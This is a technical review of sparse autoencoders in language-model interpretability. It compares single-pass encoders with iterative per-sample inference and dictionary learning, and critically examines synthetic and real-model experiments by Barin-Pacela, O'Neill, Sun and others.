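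Computing the overlaps between atoms in advance greatly reduces the arithmetic in each step of matching pursuit. But each selection depends on the previous residual, so a graphics processor can't run the steps for one activation in parallel. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the orthogonal version processes about 13,000 tokens per second on a single A10G processor, compared with 1.8 million for a trained encoder. At those rates, a billion tokens would take about 21 hours instead of nine minutes. That is practical for studying a dataset once, but too slow for monitoring a busy model in real time.

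Amortised encoders are used mainly for their speed. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that they are particularly attractive when the dataset is large and the dictionary has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions, as is usual with language models.

### A larger encoder on new combinations

If the encoder is too simple, enlarging it might help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on their three-concept data, again withholding one pair from training. They added a layer of 256 units, followed by a non-linearity, to the SAE's encoder.

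The larger encoder recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the familiar pairs, but it misclassified every test example of the new pair as a combination of concepts it had seen in training.

Suppose again that training pairs legal text with French and with dogs. The exact formula for French takes the larger of two scores, one that ignores legal text and one that ignores dogs. French never occurs with dogs in training, so the first score is enough to get every training example right, and the encoder gets no training signal for the second. The same is true of dogs. Only legal text needs two scores in training, because it occurs with both of the others, and a hidden layer helps with this case.

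An encoder that learns only these scores is perfect on both training pairs. But given a passage with French at 1 and dogs at 0.4, it returns only French, at 0.6. It maps a new combination to a familiar one, as the larger encoder did in the experiment. A network with 256 hidden units is large enough to represent the exact formula for all three concepts, so it fails for lack of examples.

The test is small, with only three possible pairs, so withholding one removes a third of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show the result in plots and report no scores for it. An encoder trained on thousands of different combinations might learn a rule that extends to the missing ones. A LISTA network might also do better, because its layers are built to subtract overlaps for any combination. The experiment covers neither case, but it does show that an encoder can close the amortisation gap on familiar data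 and still have one on new data.

### Using the reconstruction error at test time

A more expressive encoder and an iterative algorithm such as FISTA can return the same codes on familiar data, but they use reconstruction error at different times. Training uses it to set the encoder's weights. The trained encoder then computes each code in a single pass, whether or not that code reconstructs the activation well. FISTA instead adjusts the code for each activation over several steps to reduce that activation's reconstruction error.

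For the passage with French at 1 and dogs at 0.4, the encoder outputs French at 0.6, which leaves 21% of the activation's squared length unexplained. The best code from a familiar pair still leaves 16% unexplained. The true code explains the whole activation, and FISTA finds it with a small λ and non-negative strengths. We can detect the encoder's mistake without labels, because we can compute the error from the activation and the dictionary.

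Solving each case separately, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues call per-sample inference, uses only the activation, the dictionary and λ, so it doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in training. The same is true of matching pursuit, even when it serves as the encoder of an MP-SAE. LISTA and MLP encoders do depend on which concepts occurred together in training, however many layers they have.

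On familiar data, a learned encoder can be more accurate than FISTA because it can use patterns in which concepts usually occur together and which almost never do. These patterns help when noise makes two codes fit an activation about equally well. FISTA can't use them because the L1 penalty is the same for all combinations with the same total strength. But relying on these patterns also makes the encoder unreliable on new combinations.

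Per-sample inference does still depend on the training data through the dictionary, whose atoms reflect whatever combinations those data contained.

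## Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE can fail on a new combination of concepts because its encoder picks the wrong atoms, or because its dictionary doesn't contain the right ones. FISTA can correct only the encoder's mistakes, since it takes the dictionary as given. To separate the two causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data, for which they knew every concept's direction and strength.

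### The synthetic data

The researchers gave each concept a random direction with normally distributed entries. For each example, they activated k concepts (10 in most experiments), drew each concept's strength uniformly between 0 and 1, and computed y = Wz. They tied the number of dimensions to the sparse-recovery formula. The 47 dimensions they used for 100 concepts match 2k·log(m/k), which gives about 79 for 500 concepts and 139 for 10,000. Superposition is therefore much denser in the larger experiments, rising from about two concepts per dimension with 100 concepts to about 72 with 10,000.

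The paper describes scaling the rows of W to length 1. With 5,000 concepts, that would make each concept's direction so short that FISTA would set every code to zero at λ = 0.1, the usual penalty in these experiments. Presumably the directions have length 1 instead, and the estimates below assume this.

The task is to decide whether concept 1 has a strength above 1/2. In each training example, either concept 1 is active along with nine concepts from the first half of the list, or concept 1 is absent and ten other concepts from anywhere in the list are active. In the shifted test data, concept 1 is always active, and the other nine active concepts come from the second half.

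This design changes the share of positive examples as well as the combinations of concepts. Concept 1 is active in every shifted example, and half of those examples are positive. The share is lower in training, because every example without concept 1 is negative. A classifier tuned to the training data may therefore predict negative too often in the shifted test, even if it detects concept 1 well. It may also learn to treat any concept from the second half as evidence of a negative label, which is always right in training but misleading in the shifted test.

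### Methods and metrics

The comparison separates the source of the dictionary from the way each method finds codes:

| Method | Dictionary | How it finds a code |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true one | FISTA |
| DL-FISTA | Learned without labels | FISTA |
| SAE | Learned together with the encoder | The encoder |
| Frozen decoder | The SAE's | FISTA, starting from zeros |
| Refined | The SAE's | FISTA, starting from the SAE's code |
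| Linear probe | None | Linear regression from activations to concept values |

DL-FISTA starts from a random dictionary and alternates between running FISTA and updating the atoms. The SAEs include ReLU, JumpReLU, Top-K and MP-SAE. The linear probe has an advantage over all of these methods because it is trained on the true values of every concept.

They scored the codes mainly by MCC and by accuracy. For accuracy, they trained the same kind of logistic regression on each method's codes. They also computed the AUC of the single code entry that best predicted the label on familiar data.

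MCC should be compared with the score of a random dictionary rather than with zero, because it always uses the best available matching. With 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's random starting dictionary scored about 0.30 on shifted data. Shifted MCC also covers only part of the dictionary, because most first-half concepts never occur in the shifted test and so have no correlation to measure.

### How the methods change with size

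Barin-Pacela and colleagues first checked whether the problem was solvable. They took 50, 100 or 200 concepts, with three, five or ten active, and varied the number of dimensions. The oracle's MCC rose sharply to nearly 1 at about the number of dimensions the formula predicts. DL-FISTA's MCC rose in a similar way but needed somewhat more dimensions. The SAEs improved but levelled off at an MCC of 0.2–0.5, even with more than enough dimensions for sparse recovery.

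As the number of concepts grew from 50 to 10,000, with 10 active and 5,000 training examples throughout, the oracle's accuracy on shifted data stayed at about 0.97. Its MCC was at least 0.95 according to the main text, though the conclusion gives 0.83. Either way, the activations still contained the information, and a method with the right dictionary could use it on new combinations of concepts.

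DL-FISTA did well up to about 500 concepts, where its accuracy on shifted data was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With more concepts it fell behind the probe, and its MCC dropped to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. It did about as badly on familiar data as on shifted data, so new combinations were not its main difficulty. The SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

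At 10,000 concepts, the linear probe's MCC was 0.07, while its AUC for concept 1 on shifted data was about 0.93. The earlier limit on linear readouts predicts a low MCC, because 139 dimensions can account for at most 1.4% of the variance of 10,000 concepts, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.12. The AUC is high because detecting one concept is an easier task. A readout along concept 1's direction would classify about 80% of shifted examples correctly with 100 concepts and 88% with 10,000, since random directions overlap less when there are more dimensions.

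Performance also depended on how many concepts were active. With 1,000 concepts in total, DL-FISTA had higher shifted accuracy than the linear probe when up to about ten were active. As more concepts became active, DL-FISTA's accuracy collapsed and the SAEs' shifted AUC approached chance, while the linear probe's AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.88 and the oracle's stayed near 1.

### More training data

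More training data did not bring the SAEs close to DL-FISTA in a test with 100 concepts and training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples and stayed there. ReLU and Top-K SAEs improved only slightly, to 0.35–0.45, while the JumpReLU SAE got worse, falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Shifted accuracy followed a similar pattern. From 1,000 examples on, DL-FISTA scored about 0.88 and the linear probe 0.68, with every SAE below the probe. The probe also scored below the 0.80 expected of a probe that points along concept 1's direction, so training on the familiar combinations seems to have hurt it. DL-FISTA matched the oracle here, so the oracle also scored about 0.88, rather than the 0.97 it scored in the size experiment. Barin-Pacela and colleagues don't explain the difference.

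More data thus helped a method that computes each code from scratch, but not the SAEs. Either part of an SAE could be at fault. The single-pass encoder might be unable to use a good dictionary, or training might never have produced one.

### Replacing the encoder

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, the researchers kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, the codes should have improved substantially. They report that all three versions (the original encoder, FISTA starting from zeros, and FISTA starting from the SAE's code) had an MCC of about 0.15–0.4. DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, reached 0.75–0.95 at the sizes where it worked.

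Changing FISTA's penalty improved its results somewhat. The SAEs were trained with a penalty of 0.0001, but FISTA used 0.1. The dictionary might have suited a different setting, so values from 0.001 to 2 were also tried. With 5,000 concepts, the best setting raised MCC to about 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with 0.25 for the original encoder and about 0.95 for the oracle.

These results suggest that the dictionary is mostly at fault. FISTA can find the best code for an activation only using the atoms in the dictionary. If the atom nearest to the direction for French also contains some of the direction for legal text, even the best code may misrepresent both concepts.

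### Atom directions and selected atoms

The researchers also compared each atom with the true direction it matched best, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's atoms reached an average similarity above 0.9, while those of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs levelled off at lower values. The SAEs' atoms had about the right lengths, and correcting the remaining differences in length did not improve MCC, so the error was in their directions.

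With 5,000 concepts, neither approach found the right directions, and the cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only about 0.2–0.35. Random atoms would do about as well, since the closest of 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with any given concept. At this size, the methods had therefore learned almost nothing about the individual concepts.

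Good atoms are not enough if the encoder activates the wrong ones. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that evaluations often treat the alignment of an SAE's atoms with true directions as if it also showed that the encoder activates them correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured the encoder's choices separately, by counting how many of the atoms it activated matched concepts that were present:

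| SAE | Atoms active, 100 concepts | Share correct | Atoms active, 5,000 concepts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 90 | About 10% | About 120 | 0.9% |
| JumpReLU | About 90 | About 10% | About 300 | 0.5% |
| Top-K | About 10 | 49% | About 10 | 3% |

Each example contained ten concepts. With 100 concepts in total, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders found nearly all ten, but only by activating almost all their latents. With 5,000 concepts, ReLU found about one of the ten, and Top-K usually found none.

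The researchers kept each encoder's choice of atoms and recalculated the strengths by least squares. This made the codes worse, which they take as confirmation that the choice was wrong. The test is less informative for ReLU and JumpReLU, because fitting 120 or more strengths to an activation with about 125 entries can produce extreme values even if the right atoms are among them.

### Top-K SAEs

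The Top-K results don't fit the general conclusion. With 100 concepts, 90% of a Top-K SAE's atoms were close to a true direction, and the average cosine similarity was 0.93. Running FISTA on this dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.87 under shift. In the training-data experiment, also with 100 concepts, the codes from Top-K's own encoder never reached an MCC above about 0.45, even on familiar combinations.

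The two scores come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate. But it is large, and the encoder's choices explain it well. Nine in ten atoms were nearly right, yet half of the atoms the encoder activated were the wrong ones. For Top-K at this size, the encoder was the larger problem, and per-sample inference solved most of that problem.

Top-K's results with more concepts are less clear. According to the text, its advantage vanishes at large sizes, but a figure caption gives a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size. If the caption were right, the dictionary would be good even at 5,000 concepts, and the encoder would be the cause of the failure there too. The text is more plausible, because FISTA should have done much better with a dictionary that good, but the discrepancy matters for the paper's main claim.

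Top-K dictionaries are also a good starting point for DL-FISTA. Starting from one, DL-FISTA went from a shifted MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, whereas a random start took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Starting from ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved about 20–50 rounds. SAE and random starts ended at the same score. At 5,000 concepts or more, SAE starts were no longer faster, and neither kind of start led to a good dictionary.

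### Conflicting versions of the paper

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have published opposite answers on whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. In their abstract in the August 2026 proceedings of UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, they attribute the failures to amortisation. They write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-sample inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary.

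In the October 2026 preprint, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead identify dictionary learning as the limiting factor and say that FISTA on the same dictionary doesn't close the gap. They also blame dictionary learning in the abstract they submitted to ICML and on the page for their code, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), where they attribute the SAEs' failure to atoms that point in the wrong directions.

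The UAI abstract is probably left over from an earlier draft. According to the preprint, it is a lightly updated version of the published paper, and the only changes it lists are to one table. If that is accurate, the body of the published paper also attributes the failure to the dictionary, which contradicts the abstract.

Parts of the preprint still reflect the earlier view. One passage concludes that the encoder is the bottleneck because SAEs do badly even with plenty of dimensions, but that experiment didn't test the encoder separately. One appendix passage says that swapping the encoder for FISTA on the SAE's dictionary does not meaningfully improve recovery, while another says that the swap consistently improves on the raw SAE, especially on shifted data, and closes part of the gap.

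These statements conflict less than they seem to, because an increase from 0.25 to 0.4 is a consistent improvement but only a small part of the distance to 0.95. The UAI abstract's claim that amortisation dominates all other errors is much harder to defend for ReLU and JumpReLU. The claim fits the Top-K result at 100 concepts, but neither version presents that as its main result.

The swap also can't completely rule out the encoder as a cause, because it happens after training. During training, an SAE's dictionary adapts to the codes its encoder produces. If those codes confuse French with legal text, the atoms will shift to fit that error, and FISTA will later use those atoms. So poor inference during training could be one cause of a poor dictionary. DL-FISTA's success at 100 concepts is consistent with this, since it used per-sample inference while learning its atoms, but its penalty and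 training procedure were also different.

### Too few examples of each concept

A simpler possible explanation for the collapse at large sizes is that each concept appears in too few training examples. The training set stayed at 5,000 examples as the number of concepts increased. With 10 concepts active per example, each concept appears about 500 times in training when there are 100 concepts, but only about 10 times when there are 5,000.

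Putting the size and data experiments together shows how closely DL-FISTA's success follows this number:

| Concepts | Training examples | Appearances per concept | DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | About 10 | MCC of about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | About 100 | MCC of about 0.98 |
| 500 | 5,000 | About 100 | Still beats the linear probe |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | About 5 | MCC of about 0.3 |

Making each of 10,000 concepts appear 100 times would take 100,000 examples. The experiments used a training set that large only with 100 concepts. They therefore show that more data doesn't fix SAEs when there are few concepts, but they don't establish that dictionary learning fails with many concepts when it has enough data.

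At 5,000 concepts there is a more basic problem. The dictionary has as many atoms as there are training examples, so it could store each activation as its own atom. This would also reduce the penalty, because the ten true strengths add up to 5 on average, whereas a single atom of length 1 needs a coefficient of only about 1.8 to reproduce the same activation. The objective is therefore lower for a dictionary that memorises the examples than for one that contains the true concepts, and a better algorithm for minimising it would not help.

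The oracle doesn't face this problem because it never learns a dictionary. Its high scores show that 5,000 concepts can be recovered once their directions are known, but not that 5,000 examples are enough to learn those directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the field needs dictionary learning methods that work at larger scales. That may be true, but this experiment can't show whether the learned dictionary fails because the algorithm is weak or because it has too little data.

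Computing time is a separate obstacle. With up to 1,000 concepts, DL-FISTA took about as long as the SAEs, but at the largest sizes it took up to 6,000 seconds. That is manageable for an experiment like this, but language-model SAEs often have many more atoms and train on millions or billions of activations.

### SAEs that were barely sparse

The small experiments had enough data, but their ReLU and JumpReLU baselines were weak. An SAE that activates 90 of its 100 atoms is barely sparse. In 47 dimensions, almost any 47 atoms can reproduce every activation if the encoder can use all of them with positive or negative coefficients, and an encoder that uses 90 at once has nearly as much freedom. The reconstruction loss therefore does little to push the atoms toward the true concepts. Only the sparsity penalty could do that, and its weight was just 0.0001.

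A stronger penalty during training might have produced much better dictionaries. The researchers varied the penalty for FISTA, but that changes only the codes computed after training, so it doesn't show what the SAE would have learned under a different training penalty.

Top-K avoided this problem because it always activates a fixed number of atoms, here the true number. It was also the SAE that learned a good dictionary. This suggests that at small sizes, the level of sparsity during training matters more than whether the encoder works in a single pass. The sparsity level also mattered in the earlier synthetic experiment, where a Top-K SAE recovered most of 128 features at one value of K and fewer than a quarter at another. In a language model, nobody knows the right number of active atoms, and it probably differs between tokens.

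The data are also simpler than anything in a language model. Apart from concept 1, the concepts occur independently, and none is a special case of another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that synthetic SAE experiments in general are too small and unrealistic for meaningful comparisons. They provide tools for generating large datasets with correlated concepts, hierarchies and superposition. A dictionary-learning method that works on independent concepts might still fail on data like these.

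### When data determine the dictionary

Even a perfect optimiser can recover the true dictionary only if the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data rule out every alternative except reordered or rescaled versions of it. Those versions are allowed because swapping two atoms along with their coefficients, or doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient, leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

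*When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) gives conditions under which the true dictionary is identifiable. Different codes with at most k active concepts must produce different activations, and the examples must cover enough different combinations of concepts. If both conditions hold, any dictionary that reproduces every example exactly, with at most k active atoms each, must be the true one up to order and scale. That dictionary would also work on new combinations, because a concept's direction doesn't depend on which other concepts occur with it.

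The guarantee requires far more examples than practical methods seem to. The number required in the proofs grows with the number of possible combinations of concepts, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 concepts from 100. Yet DL-FISTA recovered 100 concepts from 1,000 examples. The sparsity condition is harder to do without. The theorem does not cover a ReLU SAE that activates 90 atoms per example, however well it reconstructs the data.

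Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the true dictionary. Finding codes for a fixed dictionary is a convex problem, and so is adjusting the dictionary for fixed codes, but learning both together is non-convex and can end in a poor solution. *Sparse and Spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach) shows that, under suitable assumptions, the objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary with high probability, even with noise and outliers. An algorithm that starts near this minimum can reach it, but one that starts at random may end up elsewhere. With 100 concepts, however, DL-FISTA reached the same score from random and SAE-based starts.

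### Atoms that combine concepts

Real concepts are correlated, and the sparsity penalty can then be lower for the wrong atoms than for the true ones, even with unlimited data. Suppose French and legal text have perpendicular directions of length 1. A French legal text with both at strength 1 has the activation (1, 1). The true atoms reproduce it with coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single atom halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), reproduces it with a coefficient of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41.

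An SAE with room for an extra atom can therefore lower its penalty by adding this composed one, while keeping the separate atoms for texts that are only French or only legal. If French legal texts are common, the penalty falls a lot, and the SAE will probably learn the composed atom instead of one for some rare concept.

Composed atoms make new combinations of concepts hard to classify. Suppose every French text in a classifier's training set is a legal text. Only the composed French-legal atom is active on these texts, so the classifier learns to treat it as the sign of French. On a French text about dogs, the separate French atom is active instead, and the classifier has learned nothing about that atom. FISTA gives the same result. The composed atom reconstructs a French legal text with a lower sparsity penalty than separate French and legal atoms would, so better inference makes the code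 more likely to use it.

Absorption is a related problem that arises when one concept is a special case of another. Every court judgment is a legal text, so its activation contains both the court-judgment direction and the legal direction. An SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by building the legal direction into the court-judgment atom and leaving the general legal atom inactive on court judgments. This doesn't require an extra atom, since court judgments never occur without the legal concept. The general atom still responds to contracts and statutes, but a classifier that relies on it to detect legal text will miss court judgments.

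*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes more of the failure to the encoder. It studies absorption along with feature splitting (several atoms sharing what should be one concept), atoms that never activate and atoms that activate too often. Greater sparsity usually made several of these problems worse, as expected for absorption from the arithmetic above. But reducing or removing amortised inference made the problems significantly milder. The paper also proposes LocA-SAE, a compromise that groups atoms with related meanings to limit the computation needed to optimise each example.

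If the penalty were the only cause of absorption, replacing the encoder shouldn't help much. The improvement suggests that single-pass encoders add to the problem, perhaps because they can't easily turn one atom off when a related one is active. The dictionary may still be partly at fault. A method that uses per-sample inference in training learns different atoms as well as different codes, so some of the improvement could come from the atoms.

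Hedging happens when an SAE has too few atoms. Suppose it has an atom for French but none for legal text, and 60% of French texts are legal. If both concepts have strength 1 when present, the average activation on French texts is 1 in the French direction and 0.6 in the legal direction. If the French atom has the same coefficient on every French text, pointing it along this average gives the smallest reconstruction error. The atom then adds some of the legal direction to the reconstruction of every French text, including those that aren't legal. Adding atoms can prevent hedging, but it also allows composed atoms, so no dictionary size avoids both.

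Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic data would produce little of this, because their SAEs had as many atoms as concepts, no concept was a special case of another, and most pairs of concepts occurred together only by chance. These explanations therefore apply mainly to language models, where the dictionary could be at fault for reasons that the synthetic experiments did not test.

Without a list of true concepts, researchers can check whether the data and training method determine a single dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights and found that they learned different features. Two different dictionaries can't both be the complete list of a model's concepts, so at least one run must have missed or altered some. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence, because two SAEs with the same penalty could both learn the same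 composed atom for French legal texts.

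## Does iterative readout help on real language models?

In a real language model, nobody knows the true concepts, their directions or how many are active at once, so researchers can't compute an MCC, compare an atom with the direction it should have, or run an oracle. They instead measure how accurately a classifier trained on the codes performs, how closely the codes reconstruct the activations, or how well a short description predicts when an atom is active. A dictionary can score well on all three measures without containing the true concepts. For example, a composed atom for French legal texts reconstructs those texts with a low sparsity penalty, is easy to describe and classifies them correctly.

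### Sparse probing with DL-FISTA

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared DL-FISTA with SAEs on eight text-classification tasks from SAEBench, a public collection of SAE tests. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on each method's codes and a linear probe on the raw activations. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

On layer 4 of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 atoms, DL-FISTA averaged 92.38%, and the SAE and the linear probe both averaged 92.21%. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.07 points for DL-FISTA, 0.02 for the SAE and 0.16 for the probe. With three seeds, DL-FISTA was about four standard errors ahead of the SAE but only 1.7 ahead of the probe, and the lead over the probe is weak evidence that DL-FISTA is better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call that lead small but consistent across seeds. If DL-FISTA and the probe were equally good, DL-FISTA would win on all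 three seeds one time in eight. Each task had 1,000 test examples, so 0.17 points is fewer than two examples per task.

The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, or about 24 per atom, while language-model SAEs usually train on hundreds of millions or billions. Neither dictionary is likely to have good atoms for rare concepts after so little text, so the tie between the SAE and the probe is weak evidence about well-trained SAEs.

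The second test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 16,384 atoms:

| Task | DL-FISTA | Top-K SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession in a biography, set 1 | 96.96 | 95.71 | 96.86 |
| Profession in a biography, set 2 | 95.53 | 93.55 | 95.28 |
| Profession in a biography, set 3 | 93.47 | 92.21 | 93.11 |
| Product category of a review | 91.89 | 89.65 | 91.55 |
| Sentiment of a review | 96.97 | 95.45 | 96.80 |
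| Programming language | 96.71 | 96.33 | 96.83 |
| News topic | 94.93 | 94.62 | 94.55 |
| Language of a parliamentary speech | 99.87 | 99.50 | 99.94 |
| Mean | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

DL-FISTA clearly beat the SAE, winning on all eight tasks and making about a fifth fewer errors on average. Its advantage over the linear probe is again 0.17 points, about 2.4 times the combined standard error of the two means. It beat the probe on six of the eight tasks, but no single margin was as large as two standard errors, and if the two methods were equally good, DL-FISTA would still win at least six tasks about 14% of the time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that SAE codes never do better than raw activations, but the SAE was slightly ahead of the probe on news topics.

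They say the methods rank in the order their synthetic experiments predicted. But in those experiments, DL-FISTA clearly beat the probe on shifted data only with up to about 500 concepts, and did worse than the probe with many more. If Gemma has around 16,384 concepts, the synthetic results suggest the probe should win. The results may differ because the classifier apparently had access to the whole code. A code with thousands of entries can preserve almost all the information in the activation without isolating any concept in one atom, and a classifier can combine as many entries as it needs.

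The comparison also changes both the dictionary and the readout. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report no language-model test in which FISTA used the SAE's dictionary, so the gain over the SAE could come from better atoms, better codes or both. Most importantly, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. They acknowledge this, and claim only that per-sample inference is feasible on real activations and that DL-FISTA performs better. The results don't show whether DL-FISTA would still perform better on new combinations of concepts.

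### A deeper encoder and an iterative one on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues used far more text, training three methods on 406 million tokens from the web. The methods used activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 16,896 atoms. The first was an ordinary ReLU SAE. The second replaced the SAE's encoder with an MLP that had one hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third was a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative method related to ISTA in which active atoms suppress others that overlap with them. LCA ran for 100 steps on each batch.

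To score interpretability, they sampled 500 atoms from each method. GPT-4o described each atom based on the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the words it made the model more or less likely to produce. A second copy of GPT-4o used that description to predict which new examples would activate the atom.

| | SAE | MLP encoder | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
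| Average number of active atoms | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| Atoms that never activate | 11% | 22% | None |
| Median interpretability score (F1) | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reconstructed the activations better than the SAE while using fewer active atoms, and its atoms were much easier to describe. This is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder would find unnatural features. But an MLP encoder is still amortised, so the result supports using a better encoder and doesn't show that per-sample inference helps.

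LCA's higher reconstruction error is hard to interpret because it used about half as many atoms as the SAE. That count also depends on a cutoff, since none of LCA's coefficients was exactly zero and O'Neill and colleagues ignored those below 0.00001. They say they did not optimise LCA for an experiment of this size and suspect that poor training explains its low interpretability score. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that iterative inference helps, though it doesn't show that it is worse. The interpretability scores also rely on each atom's strongest activations, so they could miss errors on inputs where several overlapping concepts are weakly active.

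### Refining an SAE's codes

Sun, Wang and Hu varied the amount of amortisation more directly in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their semi-amortised method starts from the encoder's code and improves it for each activation, while their non-amortised method solves for each code from scratch. In their experiments with these methods, mentioned earlier, less amortisation meant less absorption and fewer related defects.

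A machine-written summary of the paper gives more detail, though its figures may contain errors. According to the summary, the improvement steps are ISTA updates and the dictionary stays the same, so any gain would come from the codes alone. It gives these results:

| Model and SAE | Inference | Normalised reconstruction error | Atoms that never activate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Top-K | Single pass | 1.499 | 31% | 0.225 |
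| Pythia, Top-K | Refined for each activation | 0.087 | 2% | 0.134 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Single pass | 0.341 | 10% | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Refined for each activation | 0.236 | 9% | 0.000 |

If these figures are right, the Pythia baseline was broken. A normalised error above 1 is usually worse than returning the average activation for every input, so almost any change would have helped. The drop in absorption on Gemma, from 0.923 to zero, is more surprising. If an SAE has built the legal direction into its court-judgment atom, the sparsity penalty should keep the general legal atom off even with perfect inference. A drop to zero would mean either that the encoder caused nearly all the absorption or that the measure stopped working on the refined codes.

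More iterations did not keep reducing absorption. In another experiment, increasing the number of ISTA steps from five to 50 cut the reconstruction error from 0.477 to 0.046, but the absorption rate rose from 0.110 to 0.121. Reconstruction can therefore improve without a better choice of atoms.

Sun and colleagues propose LocA-SAE as a compromise that needs less computation. It divides the atoms into eight groups, each with its own encoder and Top-K limit, and all sharing one decoder. Atoms are grouped by angular variance, which measures how widely the activations that trigger an atom differ in direction. According to the machine-written summary, this is calculated by scaling those activations to length 1, averaging them and subtracting the length of the average from 1. An atom triggered by a single direction scores 0, while one triggered equally often by two perpendicular directions scores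 0.29. A high score suggests that the atom responds to several unrelated things. On the Pythia SAE, LocA-SAE has an absorption rate of 0.055 and no dead atoms, but a reconstruction error of 0.427, according to the summary.

LocA-SAE's separate encoders may matter less than they seem to. In an ordinary SAE, each atom already has its own row of encoder weights. If each LocA-SAE encoder computes only its own group's atoms, it adds no new kind of calculation, and an active atom's strength is still a fixed linear function of the activation. However, atoms now compete to be active only with others in their group. That could reduce absorption by keeping one group's atoms from displacing another's, but it wouldn't remove the cross-talk that a single pass can't cancel.

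### Learning the dictionary without an encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested the matching-pursuit SAE on real activations mainly from image and image-text models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, rather than text-only language models. In CLIP, the matching-pursuit SAE found atoms shared between images and text that SAEs with linear encoders missed.

On language models, iterative readout should still make it possible to use more atoms for a complex input without retraining. If the atoms have length 1, each step reduces the squared reconstruction error by the square of the new coefficient, so an extra step never makes the reconstruction worse. By contrast, SAEs trained with a fixed number of active atoms often get worse when that number changes.

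*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results with iterative inference on language models as mixed. Its method, BeFOND, has produced the best published results so far for per-sample inference on a language model. BeFOND treats each atom as either on or off, and repeatedly updates the probability that the atom is on for the current activation. An atom that is probably on reduces the evidence for others that overlap with it.

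BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates so that, near a solution, atoms for rare and common concepts learn at the same rate. With ordinary gradient descent, an atom for a concept that appears once every 10,000 tokens learns about 100 times more slowly than an atom for a concept that appears once every 100, because it contributes to far fewer updates.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND beat every other method in the comparison at detecting concepts with single atoms. It also beat them on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one property of something the model represents without changing others. Its scores kept rising as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 atoms, while the other methods' scores mostly levelled off. With the largest dictionary, it matched Gemma Scope's SAEs on probing after about 6 million training tokens, while those SAEs were trained on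 8 billion.

Detecting a concept with a single atom is a stricter test of the atoms than training a classifier on the whole code, so these results are better evidence of good atoms than the DL-FISTA scores. One of the competing methods also inferred its codes iteratively but trained its dictionary with a standard optimiser, so BeFOND's lead probably depends on how it learns the dictionary as well as on iteration. This fits the synthetic finding that poor dictionaries limit FISTA. But the comparison is mainly with SAEs, not dense linear probes, and neither test withholds combinations of concepts.

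Engineers also use per-sample codes to save memory. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) compresses the attention keys and values that a language model stores while generating text. The paper describes classical dictionary learning as often computationally impractical at this scale, so its method adapts existing SAE software by replacing the encoder with a Top-K sparse-coding procedure and training only the dictionary. This makes it practical to learn large dictionaries, but the atoms only have to reconstruct the stored keys and values and needn't match concepts.

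### Running costs

An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries. An SAE encoder multiplies it once by a matrix with one row per atom, while each FISTA iteration needs two multiplications of that size. The table gives the approximate number of individual multiplications per token:

| Method | 16,384 atoms | 524,288 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 38 million | 1.2 billion |
| FISTA, 25 iterations | 1.9 billion | 60 billion |
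| FISTA, 200 iterations | 15 billion | 483 billion |

Running Gemma 2 2B takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per token. With the smaller dictionary, the 200 iterations that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used for evaluation take about six times as many. Refining an SAE's code for 25 steps would take fewer multiplications than running the model once. With the larger dictionary, a single FISTA iteration takes almost as many multiplications as running the model.

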